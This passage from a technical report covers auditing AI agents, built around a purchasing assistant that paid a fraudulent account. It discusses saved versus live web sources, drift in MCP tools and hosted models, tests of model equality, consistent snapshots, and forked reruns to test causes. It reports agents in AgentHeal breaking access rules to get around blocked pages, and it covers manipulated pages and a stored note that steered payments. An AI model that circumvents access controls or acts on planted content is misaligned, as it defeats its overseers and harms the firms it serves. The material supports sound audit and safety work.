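| DeepResearchBench (long research reports) | 39.9 | 31.7 | −8.2 |
| LocalSearchBench (questions about local shops and services) | 36.7 | 35.3 | −1.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 54.3 | 54.3 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge, multiple choice) | 78.0 | 73.8 | −4.2 |
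| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 85.0 | 81.3 | −3.7 |

Mei and colleagues conclude that the two services give strongly consistent results, but the table supports a weaker claim. They call the scores on the three multiple-choice benchmarks nearly identical, but this is true only of GPQA, and scores on the other two fell by about 4 points. They also write that the benchmarks stay in the same order, but DeepResearchBench scores higher than LocalSearchBench on saved documents and lower on live search.

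Some of the drops could be due to chance. Each benchmark had at most 400 questions. With 400, a drop at least as large as the one on MMLU-Pro or MMLU would occur by chance about one time in twelve if the two runs were independent and the services equally good. The same model's GPQA score on the same saved documents also varied, from 55.8 in the paper's main results to 54.3 in this comparison. But five scores fell and none rose, and the two largest drops were on the benchmarks that depend most on searching. On DeepResearchBench, the model lost a fifth of its score. Mei and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the drops occurred because the mock service returns highly relevant documents saved in advance, while a live engine returns less targeted ones.

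The comparison covers a single model, so it can't show whether live search would change how two agents rank. The retriever experiment in *BrowseComp-Plus* hints at an answer. GPT-5 beat o3 by 6.6 points with either retriever. Four weaker models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored within about a point of each other with word matching, and their order changed with the other retriever. Large differences between agents may persist when search results change, but small differences measured on a single frozen collection are weak evidence that one agent is better.

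Tests on artificial sources can be harder or easier for an agent than tests on recordings of real ones. In *AgentHeal*, models found a legitimate substitute for a blocked page in 35.2% of cases on invented websites and 70.1% on recordings of real ones, probably because the designers filled the invented search results with look-alikes. The models also broke access rules more often on the recordings, in 17.7% of runs compared with 11.0%. An auditor who tested only the invented sites would have underestimated both the agents' skill and their willingness to get around a block. In *WARC-Bench*, by contrast, GPT-5 completed 73% of practice tasks on pages generated by a language model and 62% on recordings of real sites. In both studies, the tasks differed between the two settings, so the differences in results can't be attributed to the source alone.

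*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests how far manipulated web pages can lead agents to endorse something. It uses saved results, about 30% of which contain only a snippet, and its setup leaves out live ranking, the preference for fresh pages and the competition between sites for a high position. It therefore presents its attack success rates as estimates for a controlled environment, not as predictions for the open web.

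Other researchers accept the instability of live sources. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026) took its questions from an established benchmark so that others could reuse them, but had its agents search Google's live indexes instead of the benchmark's saved documents. It argues that saved collections go stale and are tidier than the real web. Live search is reasonable for a study of how well agents work today, but not for an audit of what an agent did at a particular time.

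The firm can use saved pages to test a new rule about bank details and live reruns to estimate how often the assistant would pay a wrong account today. It should report the two sets of results separately.

### What remains of the supplier's page

Suppose first that the harness saved only the text it gave the model. The insurer can replay the whole run and confirm that the false number came from the page, along with the page's address and the time. The insurer should check the address first, because the page may have belonged to a look-alike site with one letter changed, in which case nobody altered the supplier's website. But the insurer can't tell from the saved text whether the number was visible to people or whether the extractor left out a warning.

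A WARC file of the four fetches would settle both points. The insurer could open the page in a browser to see what a visitor would have seen, then run the extractor again and compare its output with the text in the model's context. The file would also need the images and style sheets, which a harness that fetches only text doesn't download. Because the file would still contain only four pages, a fork that requested the supplier's contact page to find a phone number would get an error, and the experimenter could not learn whether the assistant would have called the supplier.

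A frozen collection might contain that contact page. But if the firm copies its suppliers' websites on the first of each month and the payment took place on the 12th, the payment-details page in the collection shows the correct account number, because the false one appeared later. An assistant tested on this collection would pay the right account every time, and the firm might conclude that nothing was wrong with the assistant. The firm can repair the test by replacing the older page with the one saved on the 12th.

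The public archive is the only one of these sources that the firm doesn't control, which makes it useful to an insurer who doubts the firm's records. If captures from before and after the payment both show the correct number, the page could still have been altered briefly between them, but the captures wouldn't prove it. If the archive saves the page at random times, once every 30 days on average, and the false number was up for three days, the chance that the archive captured it is 1 − e^(−3/30), or about 10%.

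If the archive happened to save the page on the same morning and its copy shows the correct number, the insurer then has to work out where the false number came from. The attacker could have changed the page for a few minutes, served the false version only to the firm's network address, or left the website alone and altered the firm's recording. The supplier's server logs might help to tell these apart, if the supplier kept them and agrees to share them.

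## Tracking changes in tools and hosted models

Other companies run the purchasing assistant's ledger tool and its model. Each can change what it runs without changing the name the firm uses to call it, and no public archive keeps the old version.

### The parts of a tool

A tool has a description that the model reads, an input format that each request must follow, and code that carries out the request, often on someone else's server. Any of these can change without the others. Suppose the accounting service describes its ledger tool as returning "the supplier's latest entry", and the tool takes a supplier number as input. If the service rewords the description, the model may call the tool more or less often. If it adds an optional date field, the model may start filling it in. If it rewrites the code so that an unpaid invoice counts as an entry, the tool returns the account number on the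 newest invoice instead of the account the firm last paid, even though the description and input format haven't changed. The code change alone could have caused the bad payment.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and other large model providers have since adopted. The client, which is part of the harness, requests a list of tools from an MCP server and puts it in the model's context. According to the tools page of the MCP specification, a tool's definition contains a name, a description, a schema (a formal statement of the fields a request may contain) and optional parts such as a display title. It has no version field, so a client can request only the current list, not a tool as it stood last month.

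A server's list of tools may change at any time. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients, but the specification doesn't require it. The list may also depend on the caller's permissions, so an insurer who connects with its own credentials may properly see different tools from the firm. Since July 2026, servers have had to state how long a client may reuse a list before fetching it again. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind this rule, calls the figure "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee". A client may even keep using an expired list while the server is down. The same revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) puts a version number on every request, but it is the version of the protocol, not of the tool. An auditor should therefore take the tool definitions from the saved model requests, because a list fetched separately may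 differ from the one the model received.

The firm can pin the version of an MCP server it installs on its own machine. For a remote server, it can only save the tool definitions, hash them, and compare them with the current list before each run. The public MCP registry, where developers publish servers, doesn't help much. It stores a short description of each server, its packages and its addresses, but Kraishan (2026) reports in *Same Name, Different Server* that none of its 72,606 version records contained tool definitions in August 2026. API Evangelist (2026) adds that developers have no field or convention for marking a tool as deprecated.

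### How often tools change

Kraishan found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or addresses between versions. In 40.6% of them, at least one change left every identifier the same, usually a rewrite of the description by the developer. This group includes 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) that kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

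These percentages leave out the majority of servers, which have published only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed groups of servers over 89 days and found a similar pattern. Within 30 days, 11.9% had changed some part of their entry and 3.3% had changed the description. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day, which would compound to 36% in a month if each change affected a different server. The actual figure was 11.9% because the same servers change repeatedly, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

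The registry's descriptions are at most 100 characters long and are not the text a model reads when it chooses a tool. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the tools themselves in 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. They also tested remote servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. An auditor returning after three months would have lost more than a quarter of the servers that worked at the start.

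The code a server runs can change even when the server's version number doesn't. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pinned 16 published servers to exact versions and sent their 59 tools the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers, including three weather tools that had new data. A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation was giving completely different answers by day 55. The other three returned differently worded errors after a reinstall, because the software they were built with accepted any release of another library across two major versions. The firm would therefore have to pin each server and everything it depends on.

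### What the changes do to agents

Liu, Hu and colleagues had a language model update 123 servers over five rounds, telling it to keep the original functions working. They then gave 12 models the same 201 tasks before and after the updates, and another model graded the results out of 10. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions lowered scores the most, and removing tools had little effect.

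In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted a city name or a station code, and at first the agent searched by city and found all the trains. After an update, the tool's description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. Although the old request would still have worked, the agent looked up one station code for each city, searched only between those two stations, and missed the other trains.

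The team also tested 50 real older versions of servers. Scores were lower on the older versions, with GPT-5.4 getting 6.63 on them and 7.56 on the current ones. The real updates therefore seem to have helped, or at least the tasks suited the newer tools better. The researchers probably wrote the tasks using the current tools. The team reported that the test confirmed the problem, but it is poor evidence that real updates make agents worse. It is still a reason for an auditor to state which tool definitions a score depends on.

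### Testing whether a tool still behaves the same

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose a method of the same name for catching changes in a tool's code. When a firm first approves a tool, it sends the tool a large set of valid requests and saves the answers. Later it resends a secret random sample of those requests and compares the new answers with the saved ones, ignoring fields such as timestamps. If a changed tool gives a different answer on a fraction φ of inputs, m random requests will reveal the change with probability 1 − (1 − φ)ᵐ.

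The researchers tested this by replacing ten tools with altered copies. For eight of them, a check that required identical answers wrongly accepted the copy 15.4% of the time with 8 requests, 0.6% with 32, and never with 64 or more. The check accepted the other two copies at any number of requests, because none of the saved requests triggered the altered behaviour.

They also put the check inside an agent. Altered tools gave wrong values in 93 of 1,476 calls without the check, affecting 15 of 16 tasks, and in 20 of 1,159 calls with it, affecting nine tasks. The benchmark scored every task as a success in both cases, so an auditor who looked only at these scores would have missed the wrong values.

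Random test requests often miss small, targeted changes. If an altered ledger tool gave a false account number for one supplier in 500, 64 random requests would expose it only 12% of the time. The firm would do better to ask about the suppliers it pays most and about months that are already closed. A different answer about a closed month points to a change in the code, while a different answer about this week may only reflect new entries. The firm can't check the payment tool this way unless the bank offers a test copy, because every request would move money.

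### What a model's name guarantees

Providers often sell a model under both a version name, which may include a date, and an alias, a shorter name that they can later point at a newer version. If the purchasing assistant calls an alias, its model can change without any change in the firm's code, so the log needs the reported identifier as well as the requested one.

Even a fixed version name identifies only the model's weights. The provider can still change the serving software, the default sampling settings or the template that wraps the user's text. It can also quantize the model, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Several companies may sell the same open-weight model under the same name, each with its own set-up. Because replies vary from run to run, the auditor has to compare many of them to detect these differences.

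*Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), treats this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from the endpoint (the address where the provider serves the model) and from a copy of the model that the auditor trusts, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test needs a measure of how alike two replies are, such as the number of positions at which they have the same character. It then computes

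MMD² = (average similarity among endpoint replies) + (average similarity among reference replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero when the two distributions are the same, because replies from different sets are then as alike, on average, as replies from the same set. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the two sets, split the pool at random many times, and count how often a split gives a value at least as large.

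Suppose that, for one prompt, the trusted model answers "pay" 90% of the time and "hold" 10%, while the endpoint answers "pay" 70% and "hold" 30%. Two replies from the trusted model match with probability 0.82, two from the endpoint with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66, so MMD² is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. With only this prompt, the auditor would need about 60 replies from each to detect the difference 80% of the time. Longer replies and more prompts give the test more data.

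Gao, Liang and Guestrin altered models in various ways and measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Liang co-founded Together AI, which sells access to such endpoints. According to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

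A positive result shows that something differs but doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantization, a new template or a different model. The provider may also have a legitimate reason for the difference, so the paper includes a version of the test that accepts either of two common number formats as genuine. A negative result is weaker evidence, since at a power of 77% the test misses almost a quarter of real changes.

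Sending the same prompt ten times is also conspicuous, and a provider that recognised the test could route it to the genuine model. Later tests use one reply to each of many ordinary prompts. *DiFR* summarises one of these, the rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues (2025). They typically generate 100 replies to each prompt with their own copy of the model, then use the copy's token probabilities to rank the endpoint's reply among them. If the models are the same, the endpoint's reply is equally likely to take any rank. If the ranks bunch together over many prompts, the models differ.

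*API-TAIL* (2026) scores the endpoint's replies directly with the claimed model, without the 100 extra replies, and counts how many are unusually improbable. A higher temperature would also produce improbable text, so the method first estimates the temperature that best fits the replies. It then compares the count with the counts from legitimate set-ups of the model.

| Test | Replies from the endpoint | What the auditor needs for comparison |
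|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Several per prompt | Several replies per prompt from a trusted source |
| Rank-based uniformity | One per prompt | About 100 replies per prompt, and token probabilities, from a copy of the model |
| *API-TAIL* | One per prompt | Token probabilities from a copy of the model |

If the purchasing assistant runs on a closed model, the auditor has no copy of the model and can use only the first test, with replies saved earlier from the same endpoint as the reference. Ten replies to each of 100 prompts would make a usable set, but someone has to collect them around the time of the audit. The insurer could then test whether the endpoint has changed since the replies were collected, but not whether it was serving the named model at that time.

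### After a model is retired

Providers also withdraw models altogether. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires models to free capacity for new ones, and lists researchers' loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the drawbacks. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, its first model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

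If the provider retires the assistant's model, the insurer can still read the recording, replay the harness with the saved replies, and test the new payment check. It can't estimate how often the assistant would pay the wrong account or test whether an old note caused the payment, because both require new replies from the retired model. The firm also needs to know whether its current assistant has the same weakness. The replacement model's replies would show that, but they are not evidence of what happened on the morning of the payment.

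Running an old hosted model again depends first on whether the provider kept its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called this a step beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. With an open-weight model, the firm can keep its own copy.

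Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models, but not the serving software, and the commitment doesn't give outside auditors the right to run the models. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again but has set no date. An insurer settling a claim would have to ask the company to run the model or grant access to it. Running old weights on newer software might also produce somewhat different replies from the original deployment, so the insurer would need to compare a sample with replies saved before the model was retired.

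The work is far easier while the model is still available. Once the provider announces a retirement date, the firm should run the assistant on the frozen inputs from that morning perhaps 100 times with the old note and 100 times without it, and save every reply.

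## Taking a consistent snapshot of the whole agent

The firm needs to start every test run from the assistant's notes, working files, running programs and outside accounts as they stood at one moment that morning. Even if its copies of these are all accurate, together they may not match that moment, because the firm made them at different times.

Suppose a backup program copies the assistant's machine at 9:00, including the harness's list of the payment orders it has sent. The assistant pays the invoice at 9:02, and at 9:05 the firm downloads its transactions from the bank. Together, the two copies show a payment with no matching order. A fork started from them might pay the invoice again, and the auditor would be studying a situation the real assistant never faced.

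If the firm had copied the bank's records first and the machine second, the harness's list would include an order that the copied bank records lacked. The firm was briefly in that position while the order was on its way. But unless someone also saved the order in transit, the payment itself would be missing from the copies.

### Copies that fit together

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) explains when copies of a system's parts, made at different times, can be combined. It compares the problem to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. Several photographers each capture part of the scene at slightly different moments while the birds keep moving, and the combined picture still has to make sense.

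In their simplest example, two computers pass a single token back and forth. If someone saves the state of one computer while it holds the token, and the state of the connection after the computer sends it, the combined copy contains two tokens. If someone saves the connection before the computer sends the token and the computer afterwards, the copy contains none.

Suppose the sender had sent *n* messages when it saved its state, and the receiver had received *m* when it saved its own. The copies fit together only if *n* is at least *m*, and they must include messages *m* + 1 to *n*, which were still in transit. If the firm copies the machine before the payment and the bank's records after it, *n* is 0 and *m* is 1, so the copies don't fit. If it copies the bank's records before the payment and the machine after it, *n* is 1 and *m* is 0, which is fine if the firm also saved the payment order.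 Computer scientists call a set of copies that passes this test on every connection a consistent cut, and whenever it contains an effect, it also contains the cause.

Chandy and Lamport's procedure for making such copies uses a marker, a special message that has no effect on the computers' ordinary work.

1. One computer saves its own state, then sends a marker along each outgoing connection before it sends anything else.
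2. A computer that receives a marker and has not yet saved its state does so at once. It records that connection as empty and sends markers of its own.
3. A computer that has already saved its state records the messages that arrived on that connection between the save and the marker.

The connections must deliver every message in order, but the computers can keep working and don't need a shared clock. If the assistant's machine sent the bank a marker at 9:00 and the payment order at 9:02, the bank would receive the marker first and save its state without the payment.

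The combined copy may not match the system's state at any single instant. If the assistant emailed the supplier at 9:00 and the supplier sent an unrelated reminder at 9:01, before either message had arrived, the copy could include the reminder but not the email. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have passed through such a state between the start and end of the copying. The copy is therefore good enough for starting a fork, but an auditor still needs the recording to establish which of two unrelated events happened first.

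Nobody can run this procedure on an entire purchasing assistant, because a bank won't save its state whenever a customer's software sends it a marker. Developers can instead pause the agent between tool calls, when no request is in transit, and copy everything they control.

### What agent software saves today

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found a mechanism for rolling back to an earlier state in only 27 of 435 works.

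Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tested five systems that save and restore agents. LangGraph and CrewAI save the harness's data, such as messages and workflow progress. Hermes and Cline save the project files the agent edits. E2B runs the agent's tools in a sandbox and saves the sandbox's files and memory together. They ran 347 tasks on each system, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run, and looked for differences that could change the outcome of the task. The table shows the number of runs with each fault.

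| System | Saved copy left out something the agent needed | Saved parts came from different moments | Outside world had changed since the save |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 |

LangGraph and CrewAI save their data at a single point in the workflow, so the saved parts always matched, but neither saves the project files. Hermes restores the files from the chosen point but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, so the remaining conversation may describe edits that the files no longer contain. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both, and restoring only one leaves them at different points in time. E2B saves everything in the sandbox at once, so it neither left out the files nor mixed data from different times.

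A pipeline of language-model agents found the faults, and the researchers checked every run by hand. Most of the tasks involved local files, databases or a simulated household, so the outside world had little chance to change. A purchasing assistant that depends on a mailbox, a bank and a ledger would probably do worse on the last column.

Even a complete copy can mean something different when someone restores it. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions in the agents' state whose meaning depends on when they are read, such as "now", "current state" and "previous run". A note telling the assistant to compare an invoice with "the current account" would refer to a different account after the fraud.

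### Copying files, running programs and whole machines

A copy-on-write file system, such as ZFS or Btrfs, leaves existing data in place and writes each change somewhere else. A snapshot therefore only has to mark which blocks of data were current, so it takes almost no time or space to create. An overlay file system gets a similar result with layers. The agent writes to the top layer, and the software makes a snapshot by freezing that layer and adding an empty one above it.

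File snapshots leave out the data that running programs hold in memory. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), a Linux tool, saves a running program and any others it has started, including their memory, open files and network connections, and can restore them later. After one full copy, it can save only the parts of memory that have changed since. A virtual-machine snapshot pauses a whole simulated computer and saves its memory, including the operating system's, usually along with a separate snapshot of the disk.

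A snapshot has to capture the agent's files and running programs at the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring only the files leaves a live program holding contents that are no longer on the disk, and that restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have since changed.

Their comparison of existing methods lists how long each one takes to save and restore, and what it covers. The figures for CubeSandbox, E2B and DeltaBox are averages from the team's own tests on the same workload, and those for the other methods are typical ranges.

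| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Files | Running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s | Yes | No |
| Plain copy of the directory | 100 ms–10 s | 100 ms–10 s | Yes | No |
| Docker commit and restart | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker virtual-machine snapshot | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms | No | Yes |
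| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | Yes | Yes |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms | Yes | Yes |

DeltaBox is fast because an agent changes little between steps. In the team's coding tasks, a typical step changed 12.2% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox waits until the agent is idle after an action. It then freezes the top file layer and makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's program, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes it. CRIU writes a copy to disk in the background while the agent waits for the model's next reply. A snapshot becomes available only after every part has succeeded, so a crash halfway through can't leave a snapshot whose files and memory don't match.

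Dong and colleagues replayed coding agents' searches for a solution. Each search saved its state about 26 times and restored it about 28 times. DeltaBox added 1% to 2% to the time that the model and tools took, while E2B added 64% to 86% and CubeSandbox added 74% to 104%.

An audit needs only part of this speed, most of which helps agents that keep returning to earlier states. The 1.9 ms restore depends on a frozen duplicate still being in the machine's memory, so an insurer who opens a snapshot months later would have to restore it from disk, which took 9.3 ms in the tests. DeltaBox can also delete snapshots that the search will never return to, so a firm that wanted them for an audit would have to turn this off. The "Yes" for files covers only the task's own directory, and DeltaBox doesn't save the operating system's kernel or the separate program that handles network connections.

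### Planarian's statepoints

DeltaBox also does not cover remote services. Dong and colleagues say that undoing a database write requires something outside the sandbox, such as a compensating action (an operation that reverses an earlier change). Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *PLANARIAN*, which combines compensating actions with local snapshots. It runs alongside an existing harness, which sends its tool calls through Planarian.

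Planarian saves the agent's surroundings as a statepoint, which has three parts. The local part is a CRIU copy of the programs in the agent's sandbox and a ZFS snapshot of its files. The remote part is a position in the sequence of the agent's calls to outside services. The third part describes the state in words and lists what happened when the agent continued from it before, which helps a user or the agent choose where to return.

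To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for any running tool call to finish and blocks new ones. It then freezes the sandbox, copies the programs and files, records the call position, and lets the sandbox continue. If any step fails, Planarian doesn't treat the statepoint as valid.

A rollback stops the sandbox, undoes the remote changes made since the statepoint in reverse order, and then restores the files and programs. A fork creates a second sandbox and leaves the original untouched. The new sandbox can use a remote service only if the service can create a separate branch of its data, as the databases Neon and Dolt can. Otherwise Planarian blocks the fork from that service, because two copies of the agent changing the same records would interfere with each other.

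Planarian's prototype can reverse changes to SQL databases, which store data in tables. If the assistant's ledger were such a database and the assistant replaced the supplier's account number, Planarian would turn that change into three steps that either all succeed or all fail.

1. Save the supplier's row as it stands, with the old account number.
2. Make the change.
3. Save the keys (identifying values) of the rows that the change affected.

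To undo the change, Planarian writes the old row back. If the assistant had added a row, Planarian would use the saved key to delete it. Planarian rejects any request it can't make reversible in this way, so a payment sent through it would never reach the bank.

The remote part of a statepoint contains a position and a way to undo later changes, but no copy of the ledger. The firm can return to the statepoint as long as the accounting service is running and the undo records survive, but it can't give the statepoint to an insurer to load on another machine.

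Guo and colleagues compare Planarian with three classes of existing system.

| | Framework checkpoints (LangChain, OpenClaw) | Sandbox checkpoints (Podman, E2B, CubeSandbox, DeltaBox) | Workflow recovery (SagaLLM, LogAct, Cordon) | Planarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local files and programs | OpenClaw partly | Yes | LogAct and Cordon partly | Yes |
| Remote services | No | No | Yes, Cordon partly | Yes |
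| Local and remote state match | No | No | LogAct and Cordon partly | Yes |
| Agent's context matches its surroundings | OpenClaw partly | DeltaBox only | SagaLLM and LogAct | Yes |
| Snapshot | OpenClaw partly | Yes | Cordon partly | Yes |
| Rollback | OpenClaw partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Fork | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent can start a recovery itself | No | No | LogAct, SagaLLM partly | Yes |

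The last column overstates Planarian's support for remote services, which so far covers only one kind of database. A fork also loses access to any service that can't create branches.

Planarian adds little to the running time. On nine system-administration tasks, taking a snapshot after every tool call and rolling back at the end added 1% to the total time, compared with 20% for a baseline that copied everything each time. On 16 software-configuration tasks, Planarian added under 3% and the baseline added 59%. On 50 database tasks, where Planarian also had to make each change reversible, it added 3%. In a separate test, a coding agent searched through many possible solutions. Planarian's snapshots were ten times as fast as the baseline's, but the baseline's total time was only 9% longer because most of the copying happened while the agent waited for the model.

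These tests use recorded tool calls, which is a fair way to compare speeds, but the evaluation doesn't measure how often a rollback left the database exactly as it had been. An agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as high when it could return to earlier statepoints, but taking snapshots without ever rolling back also raised its score. Guo and colleagues included that test because the snapshots might change the timing of the game. Snapshots can therefore alter the run they are meant to preserve, which matters for audits of agents that work in real time.

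### Why undoing a change does not restore the past

Guo and colleagues claim only that a rollback brings a remote service to a "logically equivalent" point. The difference from the original state is small for a database that only one agent uses, where the next ledger entry might be number 1,043 instead of 1,042. It is much larger for emails and payments. The assistant can send a correction, but the supplier has already read the original email. If the bank recovers the stolen money, the firm's account still shows two transfers instead of none. If the thief has already withdrawn the money, the firm can't reverse the transfer.

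Other people may also have acted on the change, which can make a rollback wrong even when it is possible. Planarian's guarantee assumes that nobody else affects the data the agent can read or change. At the machine-parts firm, a bookkeeper uses the same ledger. If she notices the false account number and marks the supplier's row as disputed, a later rollback would restore the old row and erase her mark along with the assistant's change. *DART* (2026) argues that before a system restores an earlier state, it should check whether later steps depend on what has happened since.

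An agent restored to a point before a payment may pay again. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that each sent a payment, sent a message or changed a remote resource, then caused a failure between the action and the record of it. When the workflow acted first and recorded afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 of 96 cases, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. Changing the order of the two steps therefore doesn't solve the problem. The researchers caused the failure every time, so these figures don't measure how often such crashes occur.

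Banks and other services can solve part of it by accepting a reference number with each order and ignoring a second order with the same number. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how this fails when the model makes up the number, because after a restart it writes a new one and the bank treats the repeated order as a new payment. The harness has to assign the number and save it before sending the order. None of the 12 agent frameworks that *ACRFence* surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

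A rollback may also leave the agent's context unchanged. Planarian deliberately keeps the conversation so far and adds a notice of which state it has restored and how earlier attempts ended. This helps an agent finish a task because it can avoid repeating a mistake, but it is a serious flaw in an audit. If the context shows that an assistant's last payment went to a thief, the assistant will probably check the account number, and the auditor would learn nothing about how it behaved without that warning. The auditor has to restore the context too, using the saved text of the model request from that point in the run, and leave out the notice.

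### A snapshot of the purchasing assistant

The firm could snapshot the assistant's machine after each of the 11 tool calls in a run like the invoice run. This would take about 12 seconds at E2B's average speed, or about a tenth of a second at DeltaBox's, most of it while the assistant was already waiting for the model. The firm may need neither system, because the purchasing assistant runs few programs of its own. A copy-on-write snapshot of the disk, including the full memory store and the saved context, should be enough if the harness first writes everything to disk. A coding agent with a test server running would also need its programs saved.

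The mailbox, the ledger and the bank are harder to snapshot because the firm can't freeze them. It can export the mailbox while the assistant is paused, request ledger entries up to the time of the snapshot, and download the bank's transactions. Other people keep using these services, so the exports won't all come from the same instant. The firm can still check that the exports are consistent by comparing the bank's transactions with the harness's list of orders.

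Each order needs a reference number for this check, because staff also pay bills from the same account, so the totals won't match. If the bank lists an order from the assistant that isn't in the harness's list, the firm copied the bank's records too late and must remove that transaction. If the harness lists an order that the bank doesn't, it was still in transit, and the snapshot has to include it. Ledger entries need the same check, since the accounting service may record a payment minutes after the bank does.

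The last useful moment for a snapshot of the invoice run is between the tenth read and the payment order. By then the assistant has read everything it will rely on, but it has not yet sent the order to the bank or saved a note about the result. Since the firm can't know which payment will go wrong, it would have to set the harness to take a snapshot before every payment order.

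## Testing causes by running copies from a saved state

The firm's auditor can test whether the saved note "Trusted long-standing supplier" led the assistant to pay the wrong account by running copies from a snapshot taken just before the payment order. The auditor keeps the note in half of the copies, deletes it from the rest, and lets the real model continue from each one with a stand-in for the bank.

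A cheaper method is to have a person or a model read transcripts of failed runs and name the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), argue that a reader can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies failure. They examined a safety benchmark in which 84.9% of successful attacks had reached the agent through an outside service's response and the rest through local files. But 84.6% of the benchmark's labelled tasks delivered the attack through a service response, so the share of successes alone doesn't show that this route is more dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they could not say that either route was more dangerous. Similarly, finding that 85% of the firm's bad payments followed a note calling the supplier trusted would mean little if 85% of its good payments did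 too.

### Comparing two groups of forks

Suppose 34 of 100 forks pay the wrong account with the note present, and 2 of 100 do without it. The difference is 32 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if the auditor repeated the experiment, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.34 × 0.66/100 + 0.02 × 0.98/100) ≈ 0.049.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 22 to 42 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

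Deleting the note in a single run would have shown very little. Even if the assistant then paid the right account, the note might be irrelevant, because the assistant also paid the right account in 66 of the 100 forks that kept the note. With ten forks in each group, a typical result would be three wrong payments in the group with the note and none in the other. If the note had no effect, all three would still fall in that group by chance about one time in ten. Smaller effects need far more forks, about 600 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong payments from 2% to 5%.

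Each fork from this point needs only one or two model calls, instead of the 12 in a full rerun, because the context already contains the first ten replies and all ten reads.

Deleting a note also shortens the context, which could itself change the model's behavior. The auditor can check this with a third group of forks in which an irrelevant note of the same length replaces the original, much as Hagar used a memory about a houseplant. If that group also pays the wrong account about 2% of the time, the note's content explains the difference, rather than the length of the context.

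The forks also have to behave like the original run, and comparing them with one another doesn't show that they do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed program instead of a model. Five copies of each state, started with the same random seed, always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had matching hashes but left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the snapshots included that position, every copy matched the original. The final scores never differed, so comparing outcomes would have missed the fault. Before altering anything, the auditor should therefore run an unaltered fork with the saved model replies and compare its tool calls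 with the recording.

### What the 32 points can support

The experiment supports only the claim that the note raised the chance of a wrong payment from about 2% to about 34% with that model, context and set of services.

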